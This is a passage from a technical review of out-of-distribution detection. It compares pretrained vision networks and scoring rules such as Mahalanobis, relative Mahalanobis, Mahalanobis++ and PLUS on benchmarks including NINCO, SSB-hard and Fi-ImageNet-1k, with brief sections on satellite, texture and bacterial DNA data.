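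The choice of scoring rule also involves a trade-off. On ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scoring by the highest logit rejected nearly all the synthetic pictures but accepted roughly 45% to 60% of NINCO's outliers. The Mahalanobis score accepted less than 30% of NINCO's outliers at best, but on some networks it accepted up to 80% of the synthetic pictures.

Skipping fine-tuning did not solve the problem. With their original ImageNet-21k features, some networks had a respectable FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, but all of them failed the unit tests, accepting 40% to 90% of the images. The detector that is best at flagging unfamiliar animals may therefore accept an all-black image, and a benchmark made only of photographs would not show this failure.

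### Results in 2026

In September 2026 Rozumnyi and colleagues published results for eight networks on all three near-OOD sets and on a new set of their own, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The table shows the FPR95 of six of the networks. For each cell, the researchers used whichever of 21 scoring rules did best on the test set itself, so the figures are better than a real user could expect.

| Network | Pretraining | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | SSB-hard | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
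|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 59.4 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 24.2 | 33.5 | 49.9 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k, labels | 26.3 | 35.5 | 46.9 | 69.2 |
| EVA02-L | No labels, then ImageNet-21k labels | 16.9 | 18.8 | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 142 million images, no labels | 29.3 | 40.7 | 48.5 | 68.7 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 1.7 billion images, no labels | 18.1 | 38.4 | 51.4 | 64.4 |

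Every pretrained network beats the ResNet-50 on every set, so the advantage of pretraining is not limited to tiny pictures. But the advantage shrinks as the outliers get harder. The ViT-B/16 leads the ResNet-50 by 35 points on NINCO, 31 on ImageNet-OOD, 23 on SSB-hard and 11 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The two networks also differ in design and size, so pretraining may not account for the whole lead. Contamination probably makes the lead on SSB-hard look smaller than it is.

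The table also suggests that overlap with the pretraining data may matter. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both come from ImageNet-21k, so networks pretrained on that dataset have probably trained on many of the test pictures and their labels. All five such networks in the study beat DINOv3 on both sets. DINOv3 beat three of the five on NINCO, which takes only one class from ImageNet-21k, and all five on Fi-ImageNet-1k. This comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap, because DINOv3 is much larger than the others and its features stayed frozen. But NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k seem to be the safer tests for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

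The same results look better when measured by AUROC. The ViT-B/16 reaches 87.8% on SSB-hard and 95.6% on NINCO, about the same as its 2021 result on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10.

Recent papers also report much lower figures. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 scoring rules on the three standard networks of OpenOOD v1.5, again with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. On the ViT-B/16, the average AUROC over SSB-hard and NINCO was 73.5% for MSP and 80.0% for RMDS, the variant of the Mahalanobis score. Adding their own signal for near outliers raised RMDS to 81.5%. The best results from Rozumnyi and colleagues on the same two sets average 91.7% for the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 82.4% for the ResNet-50. Part of the gap comes from how Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the scoring rules and from the mislabelled pictures they removed from the ID data. But the gap is so large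 that OpenOOD's standard ViT probably had no large-scale pretraining. If so, someone who looks only at this benchmark will conclude that near-OOD detection reaches only about 80%, when a different starting network would add roughly ten points.

### A result that doesn't fit

In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a far better result. They compared pretrained ViTs of the same size without fine-tuning them, again with ImageNet-1k as ID. DINOv2, with images scored by their distance to the nearest training images, had an average FPR95 of 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, compared with 77.2% for a CLIP-style model.

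The 8.9% is hard to reconcile with Rozumnyi and colleagues' results. They used a much larger DINOv2 and chose the best of 21 scoring rules, including a nearest-neighbour rule, but their detector still accepted 29.3% of the outliers in NINCO and 30.6% in ImageNet-O. Zhao and colleagues' own results also look odd, because the same detector did much worse, at 29.3%, on four sets that they consider easier. Until someone reproduces the 8.9%, about 30% is the safer estimate.

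The evidence that DINOv2 outperforms CLIP is stronger than the evidence for how large its lead is. Zhao and colleagues ran another test with 1,000 OpenImages classes as ID and closely related classes as outliers. DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 17.2%, compared with 29.9% for the best CLIP method and 33.2% for a network trained on ImageNet-1k. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training captions, which describe a picture as a whole and do little to teach the network the fine details a detector needs to distinguish a donut from a bagel.

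They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k made DINOv2 slightly worse on three of the four easier sets, whereas the ViTs pretrained with labels consistently improved. Fine-tuning therefore does not reliably help every pretrained model.

### Outliers that people once mislabelled

Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest test in the table because of how Rozumnyi and colleagues built it. They looked for outliers in ImageNet-1k's validation data, among 2,597 pictures that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators examined each picture using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed. They agreed that 655 pictures showed something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet's creators had labeled "electric ray".

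These pictures were collected in the same way as the ID data, so a detector can't spot them by their source. They are also hard by design, because each had already fooled the people who checked the original dataset. More than half show something closely related to the class they were labeled as, such as another breed of dog. The 65% error rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would experience.

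On the same pictures, eight CLIP-style models given only the names of the known classes had an average FPR95 of 77.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then added other names to the list, as NegLabel does. The table shows the average over the eight models for each choice of names.

| Extra names | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8 |
| Dictionary words far from the known classes | 74.6 |
| Close relatives of each known class, from a language model | 58.6 |
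| The true names of the outliers | 13.8 |

Words far from the known classes barely helped, which fits the earlier suspicion that NegLabel discards the words a near-OOD detector needs. Asking a language model for 20 close relatives of every known class worked much better. With the outliers' true names, the best model accepted only 6% of the outliers. The features evidently contain enough information to recognise most of these objects, but the detector lacks the right names to compare them with.

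Close relatives were not the best choice on every benchmark. On NINCO, FPR95 was 44.9% with dictionary words, 50.4% with the language model's names, and 40.7% with both. A developer who doesn't know how similar the outliers will be is probably better off using both lists.

### ImageNet-200 is an easier test

OpenOOD v1.5 also has a version called ImageNet-200, which uses only 200 of the ImageNet-1k classes as ID. Its results are not comparable with those for ImageNet-1k, even though both versions use the same outlier pictures. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on both versions. The table shows their near-OOD AUROCs with the same large CLIP model.

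| Detector | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 87.2 | 73.3 |
| NegLabel | 88.8 | 77.9 |
| COOkeD | 91.9 | 81.7 |

Each detector loses at least ten points when the number of known classes grows from 200 to 1,000. With more classes, an outlier has more of them to resemble. Contamination may also contribute, since a picture of one of the 800 added classes is a true outlier for ImageNet-200 but not for ImageNet-1k. The frozen DINOv3 features scored 86.5% on SSB-hard and 90.8% on NINCO in the easier, 200-class version.

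COOkeD averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the ID data, a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, and CLIP with the class names. Its score is the entropy of the average, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. If one classifier gives a picture a high probability of showing a leopard and another gives it a high probability of showing a tiger, the average is spread over both classes, even though each classifier strongly favored one.

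Large-scale pretraining showed no clear advantage on ImageNet-1k. SCALE, a detection rule that rescales a network's features, reached 81.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50, almost the same as COOkeD with a large CLIP model. The OpenOOD leaderboard lists 95.2% for CombOOD, which is about 14 points above everything else in the comparison and higher than CombOOD's own result on far outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran into implementation problems when they tried to test CombOOD on other data, so this figure needs confirmation.

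All these methods do worse when images of the known classes are altered. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test adds blurred, restyled and otherwise altered images of these classes to the ID data, so a detector should accept them. On ImageNet-1k, this lowered the average AUROC over near and far outliers from 80.6% to 66.6% for MSP on a ResNet-50, and from 88.5% to 75.4% for COOkeD with the large CLIP model. A pretrained model helped by a similar amount in both tests but did not prevent the drop.

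### Satellite images and textures

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used two datasets of images other than everyday photographs. PatternNet has satellite pictures of 38 kinds of land use and landmarks, and Describable Textures has close-ups in 47 categories. In each, they trained on about half of the classes and used the rest as near outliers. They used a small ResNet-18 as the ordinary classifier and MSP as the scoring rule.

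| Classifier | Accuracy, satellite | AUROC, satellite | Accuracy, textures | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 94.9 | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| CLIP with class names | 70.1 | 72.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| Linear classifier on frozen CLIP features | 99.6 | 96.3 | 83.7 | 80.7 |

With class names alone, CLIP is much worse than the small network on both datasets. Adding NegLabel's extra words makes it even worse. On the satellite pictures, the same CLIP model had an AUROC of 65.9% with NegLabel and 71.9% with MCM.

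But CLIP's features do transfer. A linear classifier trained on them beats the ResNet by 1.4 points on satellite pictures and 9.2 points on textures. CLIP is weaker at matching those pictures to their names, probably because few captions on the internet describe a satellite photograph by its type of land use. A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't need that match. De la Jara and colleagues found a similar pattern on another satellite dataset, where the Mahalanobis score did far better than MCM.

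The ResNet-18 also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the table compares two kinds of pretraining and doesn't show how a network trained only on satellite pictures would do. The satellite task is easy, since a small network classifies 99.8% of the known pictures correctly. A good result on it is weak evidence for medical scans and pictures of factory parts, which may be much harder because the sign of an unknown disease or defect can be a small detail in an otherwise normal image.

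### Bacterial DNA

Fort and colleagues also tested a pretrained network on bacterial DNA, the data from their harder few-shot test. Laboratories identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, and 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from classes that nobody has studied. A classifier that must choose a known class would misclassify most of the sequences in such a sample.

The test splits the classes of bacteria by date of discovery. The ten known classes were discovered before 2011 and the sixty test outliers after 2016. Sixty more classes, discovered in between, serve as outliers for making choices during development. This is closer to the real problem than the CIFAR pair, since someone building a classifier in 2011 could not have had examples of bacteria discovered in 2017.

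Fort and colleagues pretrained a small transformer in the same way as BERT. They hid 15% of the letters in each DNA fragment and trained the network to fill them in. It eventually got 48% right, whereas guessing at random among the four letters would get 25%. They then fine-tuned the whole network to recognise the ten known classes and compared it with an earlier convolutional network.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
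|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no pretraining | 85.9 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| Transformer, pretrained and fine-tuned | 89.8 | 73.5 | 77.5 |

With the Mahalanobis score, the gain is almost 13 points. This removes about a third of the wrongly ordered pairs, compared with almost three quarters for the ViT on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. The detector still orders more than one pair in five wrongly.

Fort and colleagues also found that the pretrained transformer detected new classes of bacteria more easily when they were genetically more distant from their closest known relatives, which makes biological sense. With the convolutional network and the Mahalanobis score, detection performance had no relation to this distance.

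However, the experiment does not test large-scale pretraining, because the transformer learned only from the benchmark's own sequences. These included unlabelled fragments from the development set, which contains sixty classes of bacteria that were unknown to the classifier. The unknown classes in the test were different. The comparison also changes the architecture and the pretraining together. The result shows that the combination can help with data very different from photographs, but not how much of the 13-point gain came from pretraining, because the researchers did not report results for a transformer trained from scratch.

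## Do purpose-built scoring rules still matter on top of a pretrained model?

The 2021 record on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 came from combining a new network, a fine-tuned ViT, with the Mahalanobis score, a scoring rule from 2018. Better features had made this purpose-built rule more useful. On an ordinary ResNet, it had barely beaten MSP on this pair, but on the ViT it made half as many mistakes as MSP.

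Researchers have proposed many more rules since then. The value of that work depends on how much a better rule improves detection on a pretrained network, and on how that gain compares with the gain from choosing a better network.

### Relative Mahalanobis

Some of the researchers behind the 2021 record published a correction to the Mahalanobis score the same year. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 from scratch and measured the distance separately along each direction in its feature space. The CIFAR-10 outliers were unusually far from the class averages only in the 120 directions in which the features varied most. In the other directions, they were about as far from the averages as the ID pictures were. The Mahalanobis score adds up all the directions, so the uninformative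 ones obscured much of the difference.

A simulation in the same paper shows how this happens. Only the first of its 1,024 features carries information. The two known classes have averages of −1 and 1 on that feature, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the outliers are centred on −3 and 3. A typical outlier is therefore 8 standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 8² = 64 to its squared distance. But the other features add about 1,023 to every picture's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only 83%, even though the first feature alone separates the groups perfectly.

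The correction, called relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)

MD_k is the usual squared Mahalanobis distance from a picture to the average of class k. MD_0 is the squared distance to the average of all the training pictures, scaled by the covariance of the whole training set, ignoring class. RMD_k is MD_k minus MD_0, and the ID score is the negative of the smallest RMD_k. The score measures how much better the nearest class fits a picture than a single Gaussian fitted to all the training pictures. Benchmark tables list the rule as RMDS.

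In the simulation, the uninformative features contribute almost equally to both distances, so subtracting one distance from the other nearly cancels them. On the first feature, a typical outlier has a squared distance of 64 from the nearest class but only about 8.5 from the overall average, because the single Gaussian must be wide enough to cover both classes. That difference remains after the subtraction, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

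On real images, the benefit of a purpose-built scoring rule depends on the network. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. The frozen networks have no MSP result because they had no classifier for the CIFAR-100 classes.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no pretraining | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained and frozen | – | 67.2 | 79.9 |
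| CLIP, frozen | – | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 |

The correction adds 6 to 13 points on the first three networks but lowers the score by about a point on the fine-tuned ViT. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features, so little was left to correct. Fine-tuning also helped more than the correction, raising the plain Mahalanobis score by 27 points.

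Fine-tuning did not have this effect on bacterial DNA. With a pretrained and fine-tuned transformer, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 55.9%, and the correction raised it to 72.0%, level with MSP. Early in fine-tuning, when the classifier was less accurate, the plain score had peaked at 77.5%, the same AUROC that Fort and colleagues reported for this kind of network on this benchmark. Their result may therefore depend on having development outliers to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Relative Mahalanobis does not need them for this, because in a similar experiment with a convolutional network its AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy and did not fall afterwards.

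### Mahalanobis++

Relative Mahalanobis does not explain why the plain score works well on some pretrained networks and badly on others of similar quality. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With the Mahalanobis score, SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of NINCO's outliers, while a less accurate ViT accepted 31.3%.

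The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If that were true, the feature vectors within a class would have nearly the same length, because random variations over a thousand features average out. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were outliers, so the detector accepted them.

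This also explains why some detectors accepted black or single-colour pictures. A picture with little variation tends to activate a network weakly and produces a short feature vector.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths of 5 and 10. Dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, which keeps only the direction. The detector then uses these normalised features to compute the class averages, the covariance and the distances.

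Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of outliers. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and on NINCO alone it fell by 10.9 points. The table shows the five-set averages for some of the classifiers.

| Network | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 46.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
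| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 43.4 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | ImageNet-21k | 35.0 | 27.8 | 18.8 |
| EVA02-L | Several datasets, including ImageNet-21k | 27.0 | 19.7 | 17.7 |

Normalising the feature vectors improved the Mahalanobis score's results on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are ViTs from the family that had done best on NINCO in 2023, and their feature vectors already had similar lengths. The score's earlier success on those ViTs therefore depended partly on how they happened to be trained, and normalisation reduces that dependence. With SwinV2-B, the detector failed 10 of 17 synthetic "unit tests" before normalisation and none after. With a CLIP-based ViT, the failures fell from 14 to none.

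The choice of network still matters more than the choice of rule. Plain MSP on EVA02-L accepts 27.0% of the outliers, far fewer than any rule in the table accepts on the ResNet-50. But the best rule removes about a third of MSP's errors on both networks, and the gain in percentage points is smaller on EVA02-L because MSP makes fewer errors there.

The reason normalisation works is less certain. Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to a better Gaussian fit, and show that the normalised features are closer to Gaussian. But Li and colleagues found that a worse fit can also improve detection. They fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. The Gaussians fit the ID data less and less well, while AUROC against ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

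### No rule is best everywhere

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found that the ranking of detectors depends on the ID and OOD datasets and that no detector is consistently best, as summarised in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026).

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that the plain Mahalanobis score is weak on near outliers. On a ResNet-18, that score averaged 68.8% AUROC over four near-OOD tests, and adjusting the covariance matrix raised the average to 79.8%. Such a large gain from one change to the formula shows that the original rule was fragile on such networks.

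The ranking can also reverse when only the network changes. In the comparison by Müller and Hein, ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's activations, had the lowest FPR95 of 16 rules on a contrastively trained ResNet-50, at 40.6%, while the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 95.5%. ASH's FPR95 was 77% on the pretrained SwinV2-B and above 85% on most of the other pretrained transformers and ConvNeXts. Mahalanobis++ was the most dependable rule in the study, but it came first on only 30 of the 44 networks.

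A developer who picks a scoring rule because it performed best on someone else's network may therefore get a detector that accepts almost every input. This risk is a strong reason to care about scoring rules, even if the best ones perform similarly.

### Do the rules converge as models grow?

Barkley and colleagues argue that the choice of scoring rule matters less as pretrained models improve. They compared two very different detectors on frozen features, both of which need only unlabeled in-distribution images.

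One detector fits a single Gaussian to all the ID features and scores an image by its distance from the centre. This is the MD_0 term that relative Mahalanobis subtracts, except for a small constant added to stabilise the covariance. In 2021, Ren and colleagues tested MD_0 alone on a network without pretraining. Its AUROC was 52.9% on the hard CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 task, barely above chance, and 83.8% in the other direction.

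The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so it learns the slope s(z) of the log of the data's density at any point z. ReSCOPED compares the size of this slope with κ(z), which measures how sharply the log density curves:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the slope is −z and the curvature term is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d. When d is large, most points have a T close to 1. A point twice as far from the centre as usual has a T of 4, and a point at the centre has a T of 0. Points near the centre are also rare, even though the density is highest there. ReSCOPED flags an image if its T is rare among ID images.

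The table shows both detectors' average AUROC over SSB-hard and NINCO for three sizes of DINOv3, with ImageNet-200 as the in-distribution dataset.

| DINOv3 model | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

The gap between the two detectors almost disappears, and a larger model raises both scores by much more than the detectors differ. Language models showed a similar pattern. On a test of telling film reviews from other text, the gap between the same two detectors fell from 17.5 points with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.2 with the largest.

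The features also matter more than the rule in a comparison of SCOPED and ReSCOPED. SCOPED, the earlier detector, applies the same kind of ratio to a diffusion model of pixels, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 was 47.7%, slightly below chance. ReSCOPED reached 96.9% on the features of the large DINOv3.

On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the large DINOv3, without labels or fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues describe this as closely matching the fine-tuned models of 2021. The result is impressive given those limits, but ReSCOPED still put about 6 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with 4 for the best base-sized model of 2021 and 2 for the large one. Sharpness can't explain the result, because the researchers shrank all the pictures in their small-image tests to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them.

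The evidence for convergence is weaker than the evidence for better features. It comes from only two detectors, and neither uses labels, so they may converge on a score that a detector with labels would beat. COOkeD, which uses labels, reached 91.9% on the same ImageNet-200 tests with a different pretrained model. Barkley and colleagues call for tests with other kinds of detectors and harder outliers.

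Their results for other networks also don't fit a simple link between good features and a small gap. On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, all with base-sized ViTs, the two detectors scored as follows:

| Frozen network | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT pretrained with labels | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.110 |
| DINO | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.076 |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.058 |
| DINOv3 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.004 |

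DINOv2 gives the highest score in the table, yet its gap is almost 6 points. DINOv3 does worse with the single Gaussian but has almost no gap. The convergence may therefore come from how DINOv3 arranges its features rather than from better features in general. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks, including many strong pretrained models, and the scoring rule still made a large difference.

### A signal designed for near outliers

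Shin and Kim add a signal called PLUS to existing detectors. They argue that a far outlier does not activate the features typical of its predicted class, while a near outlier activates them much as a real member would. A detector for near outliers therefore has to check whether the pattern within those features is right.

PLUS finds the relevant features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few directions chosen out of a long list. Here the list has 6,144 directions, and each picture may use only 32. The method then works as follows:

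1. For each known class, find the 16 directions that its training pictures activate most strongly on average.
2. Describe each training picture of the class by its 16 coordinates in the space that these directions span, and compute their average μ_c and covariance Σ_c.
3. For a new picture that the classifier assigns to class c, find its 16 coordinates u and compute z = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c).
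4. Put z and an existing detector's outlier score on the same scale, and add half of z to that score.

The formula for z is again a squared Mahalanobis distance, but with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Shin and Kim use at most 300 pictures per class, which makes it impractical to estimate these matrices for all 768 features of a ViT-B/16. Estimating a 16-by-16 matrix takes far fewer pictures.

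PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 73.52% to 78.13% and cut its FPR95 from 82% to 69% on the ViT-B/16 from the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet-1k as ID. It improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks in the study. Combining two detectors often helps in any case, so the researchers also added z to 714 pairs of existing detectors, and every pair improved. The gains depended on the choice of directions. On the ViT, PLUS added 1.4 points to Mahalanobis++ with the selected directions but nothing with 16 random ones.

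MSP's gain from PLUS is less impressive when compared with older rules. On the same ViT, relative Mahalanobis does almost two points better without PLUS than MSP does with it, and PLUS improves its result by only 1.5 points. Most of MSP's improvement was therefore already available from relative Mahalanobis, a simple formula from 2021.

PLUS also leaves open whether such signals help a broadly pretrained model. All seven of its networks are public versions trained on ImageNet-1k, which confirms that OpenOOD's standard ViT had no large-scale pretraining. With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 91.7% on the same two outlier sets. Even allowing for their more favourable set-up, changing the network seems to help several times as much as adding PLUS to a good rule. The obvious next experiment is to test PLUS on a broadly pretrained network.

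### Why new detectors still report the CIFAR pairs

CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 has been close to solved for pretrained models since 2021, but papers still use it. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), for example, uses it to test a detector of the same name, built from an image diffusion model. The diffusion model learns only from unlabelled in-distribution images, without pretraining.

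A common way to use such a model is to add noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and measure the difference from the original. This works only if the model restores familiar pictures more accurately than unfamiliar ones, and that assumption can fail badly. Suppose the ID pictures form two groups, at −1 and 1 on some scale, and an outlier lies at 0. Heavy noise hides which group a picture came from, so the model's best estimate is close to 0 every time. The squared error is then about 1 for the ID pictures and 0 for the outlier, so the outlier looks more familiar than the ID pictures.

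DUO therefore also measures sensitivity, by shifting the noisy picture slightly in 32 random directions and recording how much the model's internal features change. At 0, a small shift is enough to move the guess towards one group or the other, so the features change a lot exactly where the reconstruction error is misleading.

DUO averaged 89.7% AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier detector in the comparison. It reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, but only 65.7% on the harder CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. The 65.7% was still the highest score among the 13 detectors tested, eight of which were below 50%.

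Researchers still use the pair because it remains hard for detectors that learn only from ID images. An AUROC of 65.7% is well below the 77.1% that MSP reached on an ordinary ResNet, although that ResNet was trained with labels. Missing labels don't explain the whole gap, since ReSCOPED reached 94.3% without them by using pretrained features. The pair also lets researchers compare a new diffusion detector with many earlier ones that used the same small datasets.

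DUO therefore provides no evidence about scoring rules on pretrained models. It could be useful where no suitable pretrained model exists, and Javid and colleagues also tested it on data from robot-style planning tasks. But it needs enough ID data to train a diffusion model, and they acknowledge that this data may be scarce or that training may take too much compute. They suggest adapting the method to large pretrained diffusion models.

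### Do the rules answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues raise the most fundamental objection, which applies to every rule that uses an ID-trained classifier. They argue that such rules measure either how unusual a picture's features are or how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither necessarily shows whether the picture comes from a different distribution, which is what OOD detection is meant to determine.

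A better scoring rule cannot recover information that the network has discarded. In the simplest example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of pictures from those classes correctly but barely distinguished dogs from them, with an AUROC of 0.537.

To estimate how often this happens on a larger scale, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the features of four ImageNet-1k networks to separate known pictures from actual outliers. A real detector would not have these outliers to train on. If even the oracle fails on held-out pictures, they conclude that the features are indistinguishable.

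A second test measures the harm from irrelevant features. It reduces the features to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, computed from ID pictures and outliers together, and keeps whichever number gives the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For example, if the ordinary Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 75%, the version with selected directions 87%, and the oracle 92%, then 12 of the 25 missing points come from irrelevant features, 5 from other causes, and 8 from indistinguishable features.

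For the two ViTs, irrelevant features explained almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the useful directions depended on the outliers. On the smaller ViT, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants. Relative Mahalanobis is designed to discount irrelevant features using ID data alone, but on the ViTs it improved little or not at all on the plain score.

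Li and colleagues also give an example with a single feature that shows why a perfect description of the ID data isn't enough, since the ideal rule depends on where the outliers are. The ID values follow a Gaussian centred on 0, and the outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores each value by its closeness to 0 has an AUROC of about 85.5%. One that scores smaller values as more normal reaches 92.1%, the best possible result. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the first's would stay at 85.5%.

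Training with an extra class for outliers has the same limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice.

### How far does the objection reach?

The airplane, cat and truck network is a poor guide to a broadly pretrained one, which has usually learned to distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps but argue that scale does not remove the problem. They tested 12 networks, up to the largest DINOv2, on ImageNet-1k versus ImageNet-OOD. Even with that model, indistinguishable features lowered AUROC by more than 5 points. The best of six scoring rules scored below the oracle on every network, and irrelevant features explained much of the gap.

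The paper's term for the oracle's errors, "irreducible", is too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining outliers. Some ImageNet-OOD pictures may also contain known objects, and a detector should not reject those.

On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, pretraining mostly solved the problem of indistinguishable features. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features with examples of the outliers, which made it in effect an oracle. It reached 97.7%, so the features accounted for at most about 2 points of the shortfall from 100%. The plain Mahalanobis score reached only 67.2% on the frozen features of a similar network, almost entirely because the score had no way to single out the features that mattered. Fine-tuning on the known classes raised the Mahalanobis result to about 95% without any examples of outliers.

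This is the strongest evidence that the objection doesn't prove such detectors can't work. Fine-tuning can emphasise features that separate known classes, and these often separate related unknown classes too, even though fine-tuning doesn't reveal what the outliers will be. For example, a feature that distinguishes leopards from tigers is likely to be somewhat useful for detecting cats as outliers.

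The objection still holds for choosing the relevant features. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, for example, CLIP-style models rejected most outliers only when they were given the outliers' true names. The models had most of the necessary information, but no general rule could identify which of it to use. Mahalanobis++ shows that a better rule can still recover part of the lost performance using ID data alone, but recovering the rest requires some knowledge of the outliers or a correct guess about them.
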